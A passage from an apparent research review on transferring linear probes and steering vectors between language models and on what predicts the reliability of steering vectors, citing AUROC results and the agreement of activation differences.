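| Qwen | Gemma | 91% | 70% | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma | Llama | 91% | 70% | 91% | 62% |
| Gemma | Qwen | 91% | 81% | 89% | 69% |

Probes kept a larger share of their performance than steering vectors in 11 of the 12 cases, but the two percentages measure different things. When an AUROC is close to 1, it falls only slightly as the separation between classes shrinks. A probe that loses a third of its separation, measured in standard deviations, may still keep 85 per cent of the amount by which its AUROC exceeds 0.5. When the researchers recalculated using separation, probes kept 65 to 79 per cent. They still kept more than steering vectors in all six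 truthfulness cases, but in only three of the six sentiment cases. There is some evidence that probes transfer better than steering vectors for truthfulness, and hardly any for sentiment.

The map may cause part of the loss in steering. It explained 48 to 70 per cent of the variance in activations on neutral text, but only 23 to 47 per cent on reviews. All 12 cases also come from the same three models, so an oddity in Gemma would affect eight of them.

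Moving a probe between models with the wrong rule can ruin it. When Sadeghi and Becker moved sentiment probes into Gemma with the rule for steering vectors, the share of the AUROC above 0.5 fell to −10 per cent for the probe from Llama and 17 per cent for the one from Qwen. The error would be easy to make, since probes and steering vectors are both lists of numbers of the same length.

The sentiment vectors carried into Gemma also show that the cosine between two steering vectors can be a poor measure of how similarly they steer. Their cosines with Gemma's own mean difference were −0.17 and −0.02, no higher than for vectors computed with shuffled labels, yet they had about 70 per cent of its steering effect. Gemma's own vector consists mostly of the component that neither detects nor steers, so the cosine mainly compares the vectors in directions irrelevant to sentiment. Intermediate directions,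 which contain less of that component, had clearly positive cosines with their counterparts in Gemma, up to 0.64.

### Agreement among activation differences

All the steering effects so far are averages, which can hide texts that move the wrong way. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted these texts for 36 sets of questions about an assistant's behaviour and opinions. For each set, they computed a mean-difference steering direction in Llama 2 7B from 250 pairs of texts, each pair giving opposite answers to the same question. They then tested the direction on 500 other questions. Steering lowered the odds of the intended answer for about a third of the questions overall, and for between 3 and 50 per cent in individual sets.

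The best predictor of reliability they found was the cosine between each pair's difference in activations and the average difference. The individual differences pointed in similar directions in the sets where steering worked best, while many were nearly perpendicular to the average in the sets where it worked worst. Good separation along the steering vector also predicted reliability.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun's later thesis on the same experiments, also measures how much the differences cancel. It reports that individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable sets, and more than four times as long in the least steerable ones. If all the differences are equally long, the average cosine is the inverse of this ratio, which would be about 0.5 in the most steerable sets and below 0.25 in the least.

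By that measure, sentiment should be among the easier properties to steer. Du and colleagues' shared direction accounted for 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of a typical difference between a good and a bad outcome, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.41 to 0.55. Their models and texts were different, so this is only a rough comparison. Yelp reviews don't come in pairs, so the same calculation would require pairing them arbitrarily.

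Good separation along a trained probe is less informative. The thesis reports that discriminants and logistic regressions separated even the less steerable sets almost completely, while the classes overlapped along the mean difference. But it measured this on the same 1,000 activations that trained the classifiers. Each activation has 4,096 coordinates, and with so few examples in so many dimensions, a linear classifier can separate almost any labelling of its training data. Only a test on held-out questions would show whether good probes exist for behaviours that the mean difference can't steer.

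Gemma's sentiment vector steers despite an AUROC of 0.63. This may be compatible with the result about separation, though it seems to contradict it. Braun and colleagues compared behaviours within one model, so any large inert component of that model's activations could affect all 36 sets similarly. Sadeghi and Becker compared different models and measured average effects. Counting how many reviews Gemma's vector moves the wrong way would test whether poor separation makes it unreliable.

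Agreement also depends on how the experimenter makes the pairs. Braun and colleagues tried seven kinds of prompt, some with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour and some with worked examples. For the same behaviour, steering vectors made from different kinds of prompt had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86. But on average, no kind clearly steered better than the others. Sampling noise can't explain the low cosines, because repeated samples of 200 or more pairs gave almost identical vectors for any one kind of prompt.

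Some of these prompts produced very high agreement. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that when the prompts contained instructions and no answer, ten pairs were enough to produce a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the final one for most behaviours. The high agreement didn't make the vectors steer better. Every positive prompt in such a set contains the same instruction, so the differences may agree because the prompts share wording, as in the layer-0 probe of Wang and colleagues. Low agreement is therefore a useful warning that steering will be unreliable, but high agreement is a good sign only if the pairs have little in common besides the property itself.
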